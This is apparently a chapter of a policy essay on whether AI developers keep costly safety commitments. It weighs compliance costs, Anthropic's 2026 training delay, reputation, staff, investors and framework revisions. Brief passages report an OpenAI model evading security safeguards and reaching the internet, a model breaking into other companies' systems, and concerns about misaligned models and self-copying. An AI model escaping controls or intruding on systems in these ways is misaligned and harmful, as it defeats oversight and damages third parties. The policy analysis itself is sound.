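Official estimates for AI laws mostly cover paperwork and testing. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated compliance costs for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For an average system worth about €170,000, it put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 and verification at another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, so these figures are of little use for estimating frontier developers' costs.

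In a study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That is a significant expense for a start-up with ten employees but a negligible one for a company that spends billions on computing power, and it hardly grows with the size of the model.

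California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, limits compliance costs for smaller developers by placing its heavier duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance took 20 people at $500,000 each (both numbers are assumptions), it would cost $10 million. That is 2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered, and 0.02 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. At that cost, the paperwork would not stop a frontier developer from complying. Holding back a model after a bad test result would cost more, and estimates of administrative cost leave that out.

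Forecasts of a rule's cost made before it takes effect also tend to be too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. This is a good reason not to take an industry's or an agency's first figure at face value.

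It is weaker evidence that compliance itself turns out to be cheap. For the environmental and workplace rules, forecasts of the cost per unit (such as per tonne of pollution removed) were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules had less effect than expected, either because some firms didn't comply or because the regulator had misjudged what firms would have done without the rule. In those cases the benefits probably fell short too. Unit costs were consistently lower than forecast for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. Constitutional classifiers look like a similar case, because the company was free to choose its method and had a reason to find a cheaper one.

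AI itself might reduce compliance costs further. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. They suggest that legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can largely automate compliance. This would reduce the risk of regulating too early and help small firms, which have the most difficulty covering fixed costs.

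Leike argued that inefficiency in a trustworthy AI system matters less if the system does alignment research, because it doesn't have to compete for customers. If automated alignment work on a new model would cost 1 per cent as much as developing the model, and making that work trustworthy added 1,000 per cent to its cost, the total would still be only 11 per cent. Leike added that time still matters, because developers would have to slow down if alignment work couldn't keep up with new abilities.

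Automation helps most with the costs that were already small. An AI system can draft a risk report overnight, but it can't recover the sales a company loses by holding back a dangerous model. O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger could also come too late for frontier AI, because the systems able to automate compliance might be the ones the rule should have covered.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

A recent delay at Anthropic appears to contradict the premise that developers do only what is profitable. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph containing the announcement. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model weights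 and the quality of the model's alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race and left open a longer delay if progress by January was not good enough.

OpenAI had also slowed down, but under more pressure. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A company that stops after an accident may simply be protecting itself. Anthropic's decision is more interesting because, according to Amodei, nothing had gone wrong.

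It is unclear how far the 42-day delay set Anthropic back. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days' delay to dangerous capabilities, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than 42 days because Anthropic's other research and development continues. If it is about right, Anthropic gave up little progress towards the most powerful systems, and the episode fits fairly well with the argument that developers follow safety procedures only when they lose little by doing so.

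The AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't measure how much money Anthropic loses, however. Releasing a new model six weeks late can cost a company six weeks of extra sales even if the date of the first dangerous system barely moves. The pause on general releases is probably better evidence of willingness to give up revenue, because it held back products that were closer to earning money. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be, which depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

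Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time and computing power on later stages of training regardless. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Both points are reasonable, but neither commenter gave evidence. Anthropic could also afford a delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company had raised $81 billion when it went public eleven days earlier.

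A defender of the premise can reply that the delay did benefit the company, through reputation, recruitment or protection against theft. It may have, but if every benefit a company might care about counts, the premise excludes nothing. A weaker version, that developers are less likely to follow costlier procedures, holds up better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, which is roughly what the weaker version predicts.

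The delay is also poor evidence that promises constrain developers. Amodei described a recent decision to demand a higher standard than before, not a published rule that required the delay. The episode shows that a developer was willing to wait when its leaders wanted to, but not that it would have done so because of an earlier promise.

### What competition takes away

Amodei doesn't think the delay refutes the premise that competition makes caution expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced the delay, he called this race "very real", although he believes that companies can also push each other towards better practices. Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive costs of slowing down.

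In the second essay, Amodei proposed that the law impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic, acting alone, will try 14 days as an experiment, which is roughly a sixth to a quarter of what its chief executive would accept if the rule applied to everyone.

| Waiting period, if kept up throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
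|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the AI Futures Project's median projections, and they are highly uncertain. Part of the difference between 14 and 60 days may be ordinary caution about an untested method. The rest seems to come from competition, which suggests that a developer with sincere concerns still does much less alone than it would under a rule that applied to all developers.

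A delay hurts a company less commercially when its rivals slow down at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training once by late July, after one of its models broke into other companies' systems. Another slowdown in September would have made Anthropic's six-week delay less dangerous commercially. But a company can't plan its own delays around its competitors' accidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the summer's slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

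### Safety that benefits the developer

Everyday safety can also improve the developer's product, so the premise that outsiders receive most of the benefit is too sweeping. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Human raters even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Training the model to follow instructions made it a better product, so the performance tax was negative. Security protects both outsiders and the developer, because a model's weights are among the company's most valuable assets and could help a criminal or a hostile state if stolen.

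Companies adopt procedures that benefit them this much whether or not they have committed to them. The premise matters for procedures they would not otherwise adopt. A developer has commercial reasons to protect its weights against a rival company, but much weaker ones to spend several times more on keeping out a foreign intelligence service if most of the harm from that theft would fall on other people. Leike's figures for InstructGPT also leave out content restrictions, which he thought might impose a further performance tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

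### Dearer violations and empty rules

A government can make skipping safety procedures more expensive, so even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that reformers should concentrate on making the procedures cheap. In the previous section's worked example, raising the fine from 1 to 100 made the developer comply, and so did halving the procedure's cost.

A penalty works only if someone can detect the violation and has the authority to punish it, whereas a cheap procedure can spread to a country whose government has no interest in enforcement, and a company may use it even when nobody is checking. But some procedures can't become cheap. If the only safe response to a test result is to keep a finished model off the market for a year, the company loses a year of sales, though research may eventually shorten the delay. A developer will accept that loss only if skipping the procedure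 would be very costly or its leaders care a great deal about safety. Mowshowitz doubts that liability for damage alone can make skipping costly enough, and Amodei likewise wants regulation in addition to liability.

Penalties can also make safety procedures cheaper over time. A company that is fined for every unsafe release has a reason to pay engineers to find a less expensive way of being safe, a reason it would not have if it could skip the procedure without penalty.

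A low cost doesn't show that a procedure is worth having, because a rule may be cheap only because it requires little. The procedure in the worked example costs $100 million and prevents an expected loss of $200 million. Suppose another procedure, such as a yearly statement of safety principles, costs $1 million and lowers the probability of the same $50,000 million accident by 0.00001, which prevents an expected loss of $0.5 million. The statement costs more than it is worth, but nearly every developer would adopt it. Few would adopt the expensive procedure unprompted, although society would gain $100 million from it.

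Governments like to announce a long list of signatories, so negotiations over voluntary rules tend to favour statements that are easy to sign. Outsiders learn little from high compliance with such rules, or from a certificate that careless firms can obtain as easily as careful ones.

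## Reputation, customers, staff and investors as incentives

In the worked example, a developer caught skipping its safety procedure paid a fine of 1 and lost reputation worth 60. The White House commitments carry no fines, so their enforcement depends mostly on reputation. A firm's reputation is what outsiders expect of it. It gives the firm a reason to behave well only if an outsider can see what the firm did, cares about it, and can respond in a way that matters to the firm, such as buying elsewhere.

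These three links multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole incentive. Suppose the developer earns a profit of 2,000 from its customers (in millions of dollars, as before). Half of the customers hear about the skipped procedure, a fifth of those care, and 30 per cent of those who care can switch to another supplier. The developer loses 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3 per cent of its profit, which is the 60 in the example. With everything else unchanged, the loss would have to reach 139 for compliance to be profitable. Doubling the share of customers who care would raise the loss only to 120, and if nobody can switch, the loss is zero regardless of how many care.

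### What customers notice

Customers notice wrong answers, refusals and outages, but they can't see how well a company guards its model weights or whether it ran a test before release. Most of them also care mainly about harm to themselves, and a travel agency that buys a chatbot bears almost none of the risk that someone will use the same model to plan a biological attack. Customers can easily switch suppliers, but they will probably reward safety mainly where it improves the product, as it did with InstructGPT.

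There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that anyone pays extra for a lower risk of catastrophe, and most of it is opinion. Amodei writes that responsible practices "sometimes" help to win customers, a weaker claim than he makes about recruits. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, predicts that failures by AI agents will damage the trust of business customers.

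Sales in the third quarter of 2026, however, suggest that not many buyers were choosing on safety. By late July one of OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems, about as visible a safety failure as the industry has had. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent over the three months, to $16.8 billion, which he considers slow by its standards. His explanations include models that users disliked, data-retention problems with another model, and an impressive rival from OpenAI. Large customers can take more than a quarter to change suppliers, so some reaction to the break-ins may have come later.

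### A buyer that disliked the commitment

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, all three links were strong and worked against the commitment. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed in February 2026. President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026).

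The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, and barred the government from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off from federal work (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

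Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

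The $200 million contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. At its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, the company takes in that much in little more than a day. The designation also affects defence contractors, who can't use Claude for Pentagon work, and it may frighten customers with no connection to the military. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who might delay purchases, drop them or demand extra contractual protection. If customers worth 1 per cent of revenue stayed away for one quarter, Anthropic would lose $168 million, nearly as much as the contract was worth.

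Anthropic could afford this, but a start-up that got half its revenue from the Pentagon would probably have had to give in or close. A developer that hasn't yet promised any limits on use now has a reason not to, especially given the majority's argument. Any company that can train a model to refuse a request could also, in principle, alter it against a buyer's wishes, so a buyer who wants no refusals can treat the safeguard as a defect. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what the government may count as a supply-chain risk.

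Still, the case is better evidence that a commitment can bind than most of what the White House signatories have done. Anthropic had the limits in writing, and when a powerful customer demanded that it relax them, it refused and lost the business. However, the limits covered how customers may use a model, so the case doesn't show that the company would hold back a dangerous model of its own if doing so cost it much more money.

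### Staff

Employees see far more of a developer's safety practices than customers do, because they run the tests and attend the meetings. Many care a good deal about safety, and a developer that loses a leading researcher becomes less able to compete. If concern for reputation changes what developers do, it is therefore most likely to do so through their staff.

Amodei believes that competition for recruits encourages AI companies to adopt responsible practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that once a few have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because a rival can copy a practice more easily than it can replace the people it lost. But Amodei gives no count and names no practice in this passage, and he has an obvious interest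 in people believing the claim. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits can see from outside the company.

A company that recruits on its safety record hires people who may leave if they stop believing in it. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote in a post that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views within a day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. That autumn David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's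 safety reports, also resigned, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on staff who care about safety to leave the frontier companies.

Bengio's advice has a drawback. A resignation is visible and hard to fake, but an employee can resign only once, and the company then has one fewer person who knows what is happening and objects to it. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will on average be less worried. Leaving makes most sense for an individual researcher who can no longer change anything by staying.

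Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report published on 24 November. The sources said that many current employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training of new models to stop. Researchers said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

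Anthropic and OpenAI both made changes that autumn. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, in which Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work even before the larger move of more than 100. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

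It is hard to establish whether staff pressure caused any of this. In the September essay, Amodei gave other reasons, the first being how fast AI had advanced since the summer. The idea of pacing had also been circulating among employees for months. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's co-founders, so this was hardly a staff protest against management. Anthropic's six-week training delay can't have been a response to the Axios report, because a company spokesperson had already cited pretraining delays in it, six days before Amodei's announcement. The fears behind the report could still have contributed to the delay.

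The July statement also shows a limit on what staff can achieve. They can make carelessness more damaging to their own company, but they can't make its rivals slow down. The statement's signatories cited intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they took their request to the government instead of their employers. Coxon similarly told the *Wall Street Journal* that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

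### Investors and the prospectus

Anthropic disclosed its business risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, published on 26 October 2026. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages list these risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the company's technology. According to Nolan's account of the filing, Anthropic warned that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, so a misaligned model could undermine its safety work. It also warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

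The State of AI points out that talk of extinction used to carry little risk for Anthropic and set it apart from competitors, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. That makes the prospectus's warnings more credible than a blog post, but they also protect the company, since shareholders can't easily complain later about a danger it disclosed. Mowshowitz thinks that in the prospectus Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He takes the document to mean that, apart from embedded evaluators, the company would pace itself only if the whole industry did. A month later it delayed its training run on its own, so it either changed its mind or had understated to investors what it was prepared to do.

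Investors can't force Anthropic to speed up its releases or to be more cautious. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their joint company. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

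Investors can sell their shares, which matters to a company that needs capital. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand when it filed. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and would reduce the value of any shares employees own.

In the first test of how investors respond to caution, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the training delay. To attribute the rise to the delay, an analyst would need to compare it with the rise expected from that day's movement in the whole market, but the shares had traded for only eleven days, too few to show how much they normally move. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption may also have affected the price, as may some buyers' relief at hearing that no incident lay behind the delay.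 Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always punish a developer for slowing down.

In other industries, share prices can fall steeply after an accident. BP's shares lost about half their value in the ten weeks after its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in April 2010. But BP also faced an enormous bill for the clean-up, fines and lawsuits, which gave even investors unconcerned about the Gulf of Mexico a reason to sell. Much of what looks like a reputational penalty may be the market's estimate of legal costs. Rolfes likewise lists liability, tighter regulation and security spending among the ways a failure at an AI company would affect its shareholders. To that extent, investors pass on the pressure of the law, and they have little reason to react to harm the developer would never have to pay for.

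### When firms share a reputation

Outsiders often can't tell one AI company from another, so an accident at one damages the rest. Coxon condemned two companies in one sentence. A voter who reads about an AI system breaking into a company's computers may want stricter rules for every developer.

A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to care about its rivals' safety. It also encourages free riding, in which a firm benefits from the reputation its rivals' efforts earn without contributing itself. For example, five equal firms might each be able to follow a procedure that costs 30. Each firm that follows it spares the industry an expected reputational loss of 100, or 20 per firm.

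| | Cost to the firm | Loss it is spared | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply: each firm | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Four comply: the one that skips | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Four comply: each of the four | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Nobody complies: each firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firm gains 10 by skipping, whatever the others do. But each firm that skips costs its four rivals 20 apiece, or 80 in all, so together they would gain by spending less than 80 to make it comply. They could refuse to share security information with it, set up an industry body with entry rules, as chemical companies did with the Responsible Care programme, or ask the government for a law. But policing also costs money, and each of the four would prefer that the other three paid for it.

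A law solves that problem because taxpayers fund the enforcement. This may partly explain why Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, a response noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf suggests a less flattering motive for the proposal, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Firms that police their rivals may be protecting the industry's shared reputation or their own lead, and the same rule can protect both.

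### Would grades for AI safety work?

A public rating distinguishes between firms again, because a poor grade applies to one company. The best-known study of what happens after a poor grade is by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel. An early version, *Shamed and Able* (2007), used a major rating agency's decision to expand the scope of its ratings. The agency's customers were investors who wanted to hold shares in responsible companies and avoid the others. Because the agency chose which firms to rate, the study avoids one of the selection effects that trouble studies of voluntary schemes, where firms choose whether to join. It covered the environmental performance of more than 650 American firms.

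*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) argues that a poor rating is especially likely to prompt a response, above all when improvement is inexpensive or promises the firm a larger benefit. Among the poorly rated firms in the study, those that could improve cheaply improved the most. One worry about such results is that a firm rated after an unusually bad year would tend to improve anyway.

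Favourable ratings may do little to improve companies' behaviour, and may even worsen it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research finding that companies gave less to charity after a rating identified them as generous donors. The researchers suspect that managers didn't want to look careless with shareholders' money and were wary of the extra scrutiny. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise companies for favourable ratings, though slowly. These companies had given more than others for many years before the rating existed, so a return to normal after one exceptional year doesn't explain the drop. The research concerns charity rather than safety, but an AI developer with the top grade could also conclude that it was doing more than it needed to.

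AI developers already receive grades, for example in the AI Safety Index. If they respond as the polluters did, they will make the easiest improvements. A company can gain a point by publishing a missing whistleblower policy, which takes a week, while leaving a rule that would keep a finished model off the market for months as weak as before. A grader who wants to change the harder behaviour has to give it enough weight that a company can't earn a good grade through easy fixes alone.

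Outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but a grader of AI companies relies heavily on what they publish. The environmental ratings also reached investors who had already decided to avoid irresponsible firms. For AI, staff and recruits look like the most promising equivalent, because they care about safety and can work elsewhere. The small number of developers may also make ratings more effective. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* starts from the idea that firms respond more to a rating when more of their peers have one, and a grader can cover every frontier developer in a single table. But if all of them get poor grades, researchers who want to work on frontier models can't credibly threaten to leave for a safer competitor.

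## How well AI companies have kept their promises

A safety promise costs a developer almost nothing to make, but keeping it years later can be expensive. The promise is a credible commitment if the developer will still have reason to keep it then. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, but resolving not to steer towards them would have been useless because their song would change what he wanted. So he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders until the ship had passed.

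Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has adequate safeguards. Two years later it has such a model and no safeguards, and waiting for them would cost $500 million (all figures here are invented). If breaking the promise would cost $300 million in lost staff, customers and goodwill, the company releases the model. If breaking it would cost $600 million, the company waits. But a company that wrote its own promise can also revise it, and publishing a revision with reasons probably does less damage than openly breaking the promise. If revising would cost only $50 million, the company revises the promise instead of waiting, even if breaking it would cost $600 million. The company therefore keeps its original promise only if waiting costs less than both breaking the promise and revising it.

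Outsiders learn little from a signature, as the same numbers show. The company gains goodwill as soon as it signs. If there is a one in ten chance that the promise ever becomes expensive to keep, and revising it would then cost 50, signing has an expected cost of 5. The promise binds only if someone other than the people who want to release the model can block the release or make the company worse off for going ahead. That could be a court, a board with a veto, or staff who would resign.

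### Scores for the White House pledges

In the fullest check on promises to a government, Wang and colleagues scored the 16 White House signatories on 30 indicators. The average score was 53 per cent in their preprint and 52 per cent in the abstract they published in conference proceedings in October 2025. The higher figure fits better with the averages for the separate groups of signatories.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Apple signed only in July 2024, five months before the cutoff for evidence. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. On six of the eight pledges, at least one company earned full marks, so companies that wanted to document their compliance could usually do so.

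The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This pledge had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. The other five companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned 8 of a possible 15 points, so even those that published something about their security documented only about half of what they had promised.

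Some of the zero scores are weaker evidence of broken promises than they appear. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pledge to protect model weights suits some signatories poorly, because they largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. On a literal reading, a company that never built such a model could do nothing without breaking its promise.

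### What published evidence can show

Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they considered it fairer to score companies only on what they control. The score therefore also depends on how much a company documents. A company that took 24 of the 30 steps but documented only half of them would score 40 per cent, while one that took 15 and documented them all would score 50 per cent.

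The method can also make a company look better than it is. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed how signatories were carrying out the pledges after one year. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had the bug bounty programmes they had promised, but these excluded jailbreaks. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the pledges specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

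OpenAI's case shows that a company can earn credit for safety testing even if it rushed the tests. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that the company rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, in one week. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI could still earn the point for internal red-teaming, because the indicator depends on whether a company documents such testing, not on how long the testing took.

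The scores are therefore good evidence about disclosure but only moderate evidence about conduct. The lowest scores are the most informative, because a company that has published nothing about a promise it made at the White House has either ignored the promise or doesn't think it owes the public an account.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Ten of the 16 original signatories did so, if a draft from xAI counts. Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023) and Google (a few days before the Seoul summit) already had one. Naver followed in June 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025.

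Six companies published in the month of the deadline, which is some of the better evidence that a commitment led companies to do something they would not have done otherwise. A few of them might have written a framework eventually, since rivals had them, but the timing is hard to explain without the promise. However, the promise's effect was on a document, and producing a document takes little effort. Nor did the promise work on every company. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) signed at Seoul, and more than two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies.

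Some of the published frameworks would be difficult to break because they leave the companies so much discretion. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's procedures don't link crossing a threshold to any decision about releasing the model. It also found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people a promise is meant to restrain may therefore also decide whether it applies.

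### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, adding that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

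Outsiders could verify the public acknowledgement. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own assessment, made just after a competitor has released a strong product, when OpenAI has a commercial reason to find that the conditions are met. The last condition requires OpenAI to be more protective than the competitor, which demands very little if the competitor has no safeguards. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could allow all the others to loosen their rules.

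One argument for the clause is that the public knows in advance when the company might relax its rules, which is more honest than an absolute promise that everyone involved expects the company to abandon under pressure. Another is that a safeguard achieves less once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. But the clause also makes it easier for a company to back out of its commitments, because a company that weakens its safeguards under the clause can say that it followed its own rules.

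Fortune (2025) reported that the clause about rivals drew criticism, and that the same revision replaced mandatory testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation with testing the company would consider voluntarily. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay from the AI safety community, makes the more basic criticism that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI had also not yet worked out how to respond to models that reach Critical, the framework's highest level of danger. If the essay is right, the company may never need the clause about rivals, because the ordinary requirements already give it wide discretion.

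### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a much firmer promise. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. It also contained an exception resembling OpenAI's clause. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

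The policy used AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build its misuse filters and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own account, but the dates are consistent with it.

Anthropic (2026) also reported small lapses when it reviewed its own compliance after the first year. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal, which is believable. Few companies volunteer such a list, but one of Anthropic's remedies was to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six.

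A later revision is more troubling. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand any sophisticated insiders. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor and argued that someone planning a biological attack is more likely to get around a model's safeguards with a universal jailbreak than by stealing its weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month that ASL-3 first came into use, which invites suspicion.

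Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists the situations in which the company still makes commitments based on what its competitors are doing.

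| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
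| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix but follows from the other three. It is probably the most common situation, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to delay is therefore weakest in a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to skip precautions is strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

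### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change, chiefly a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

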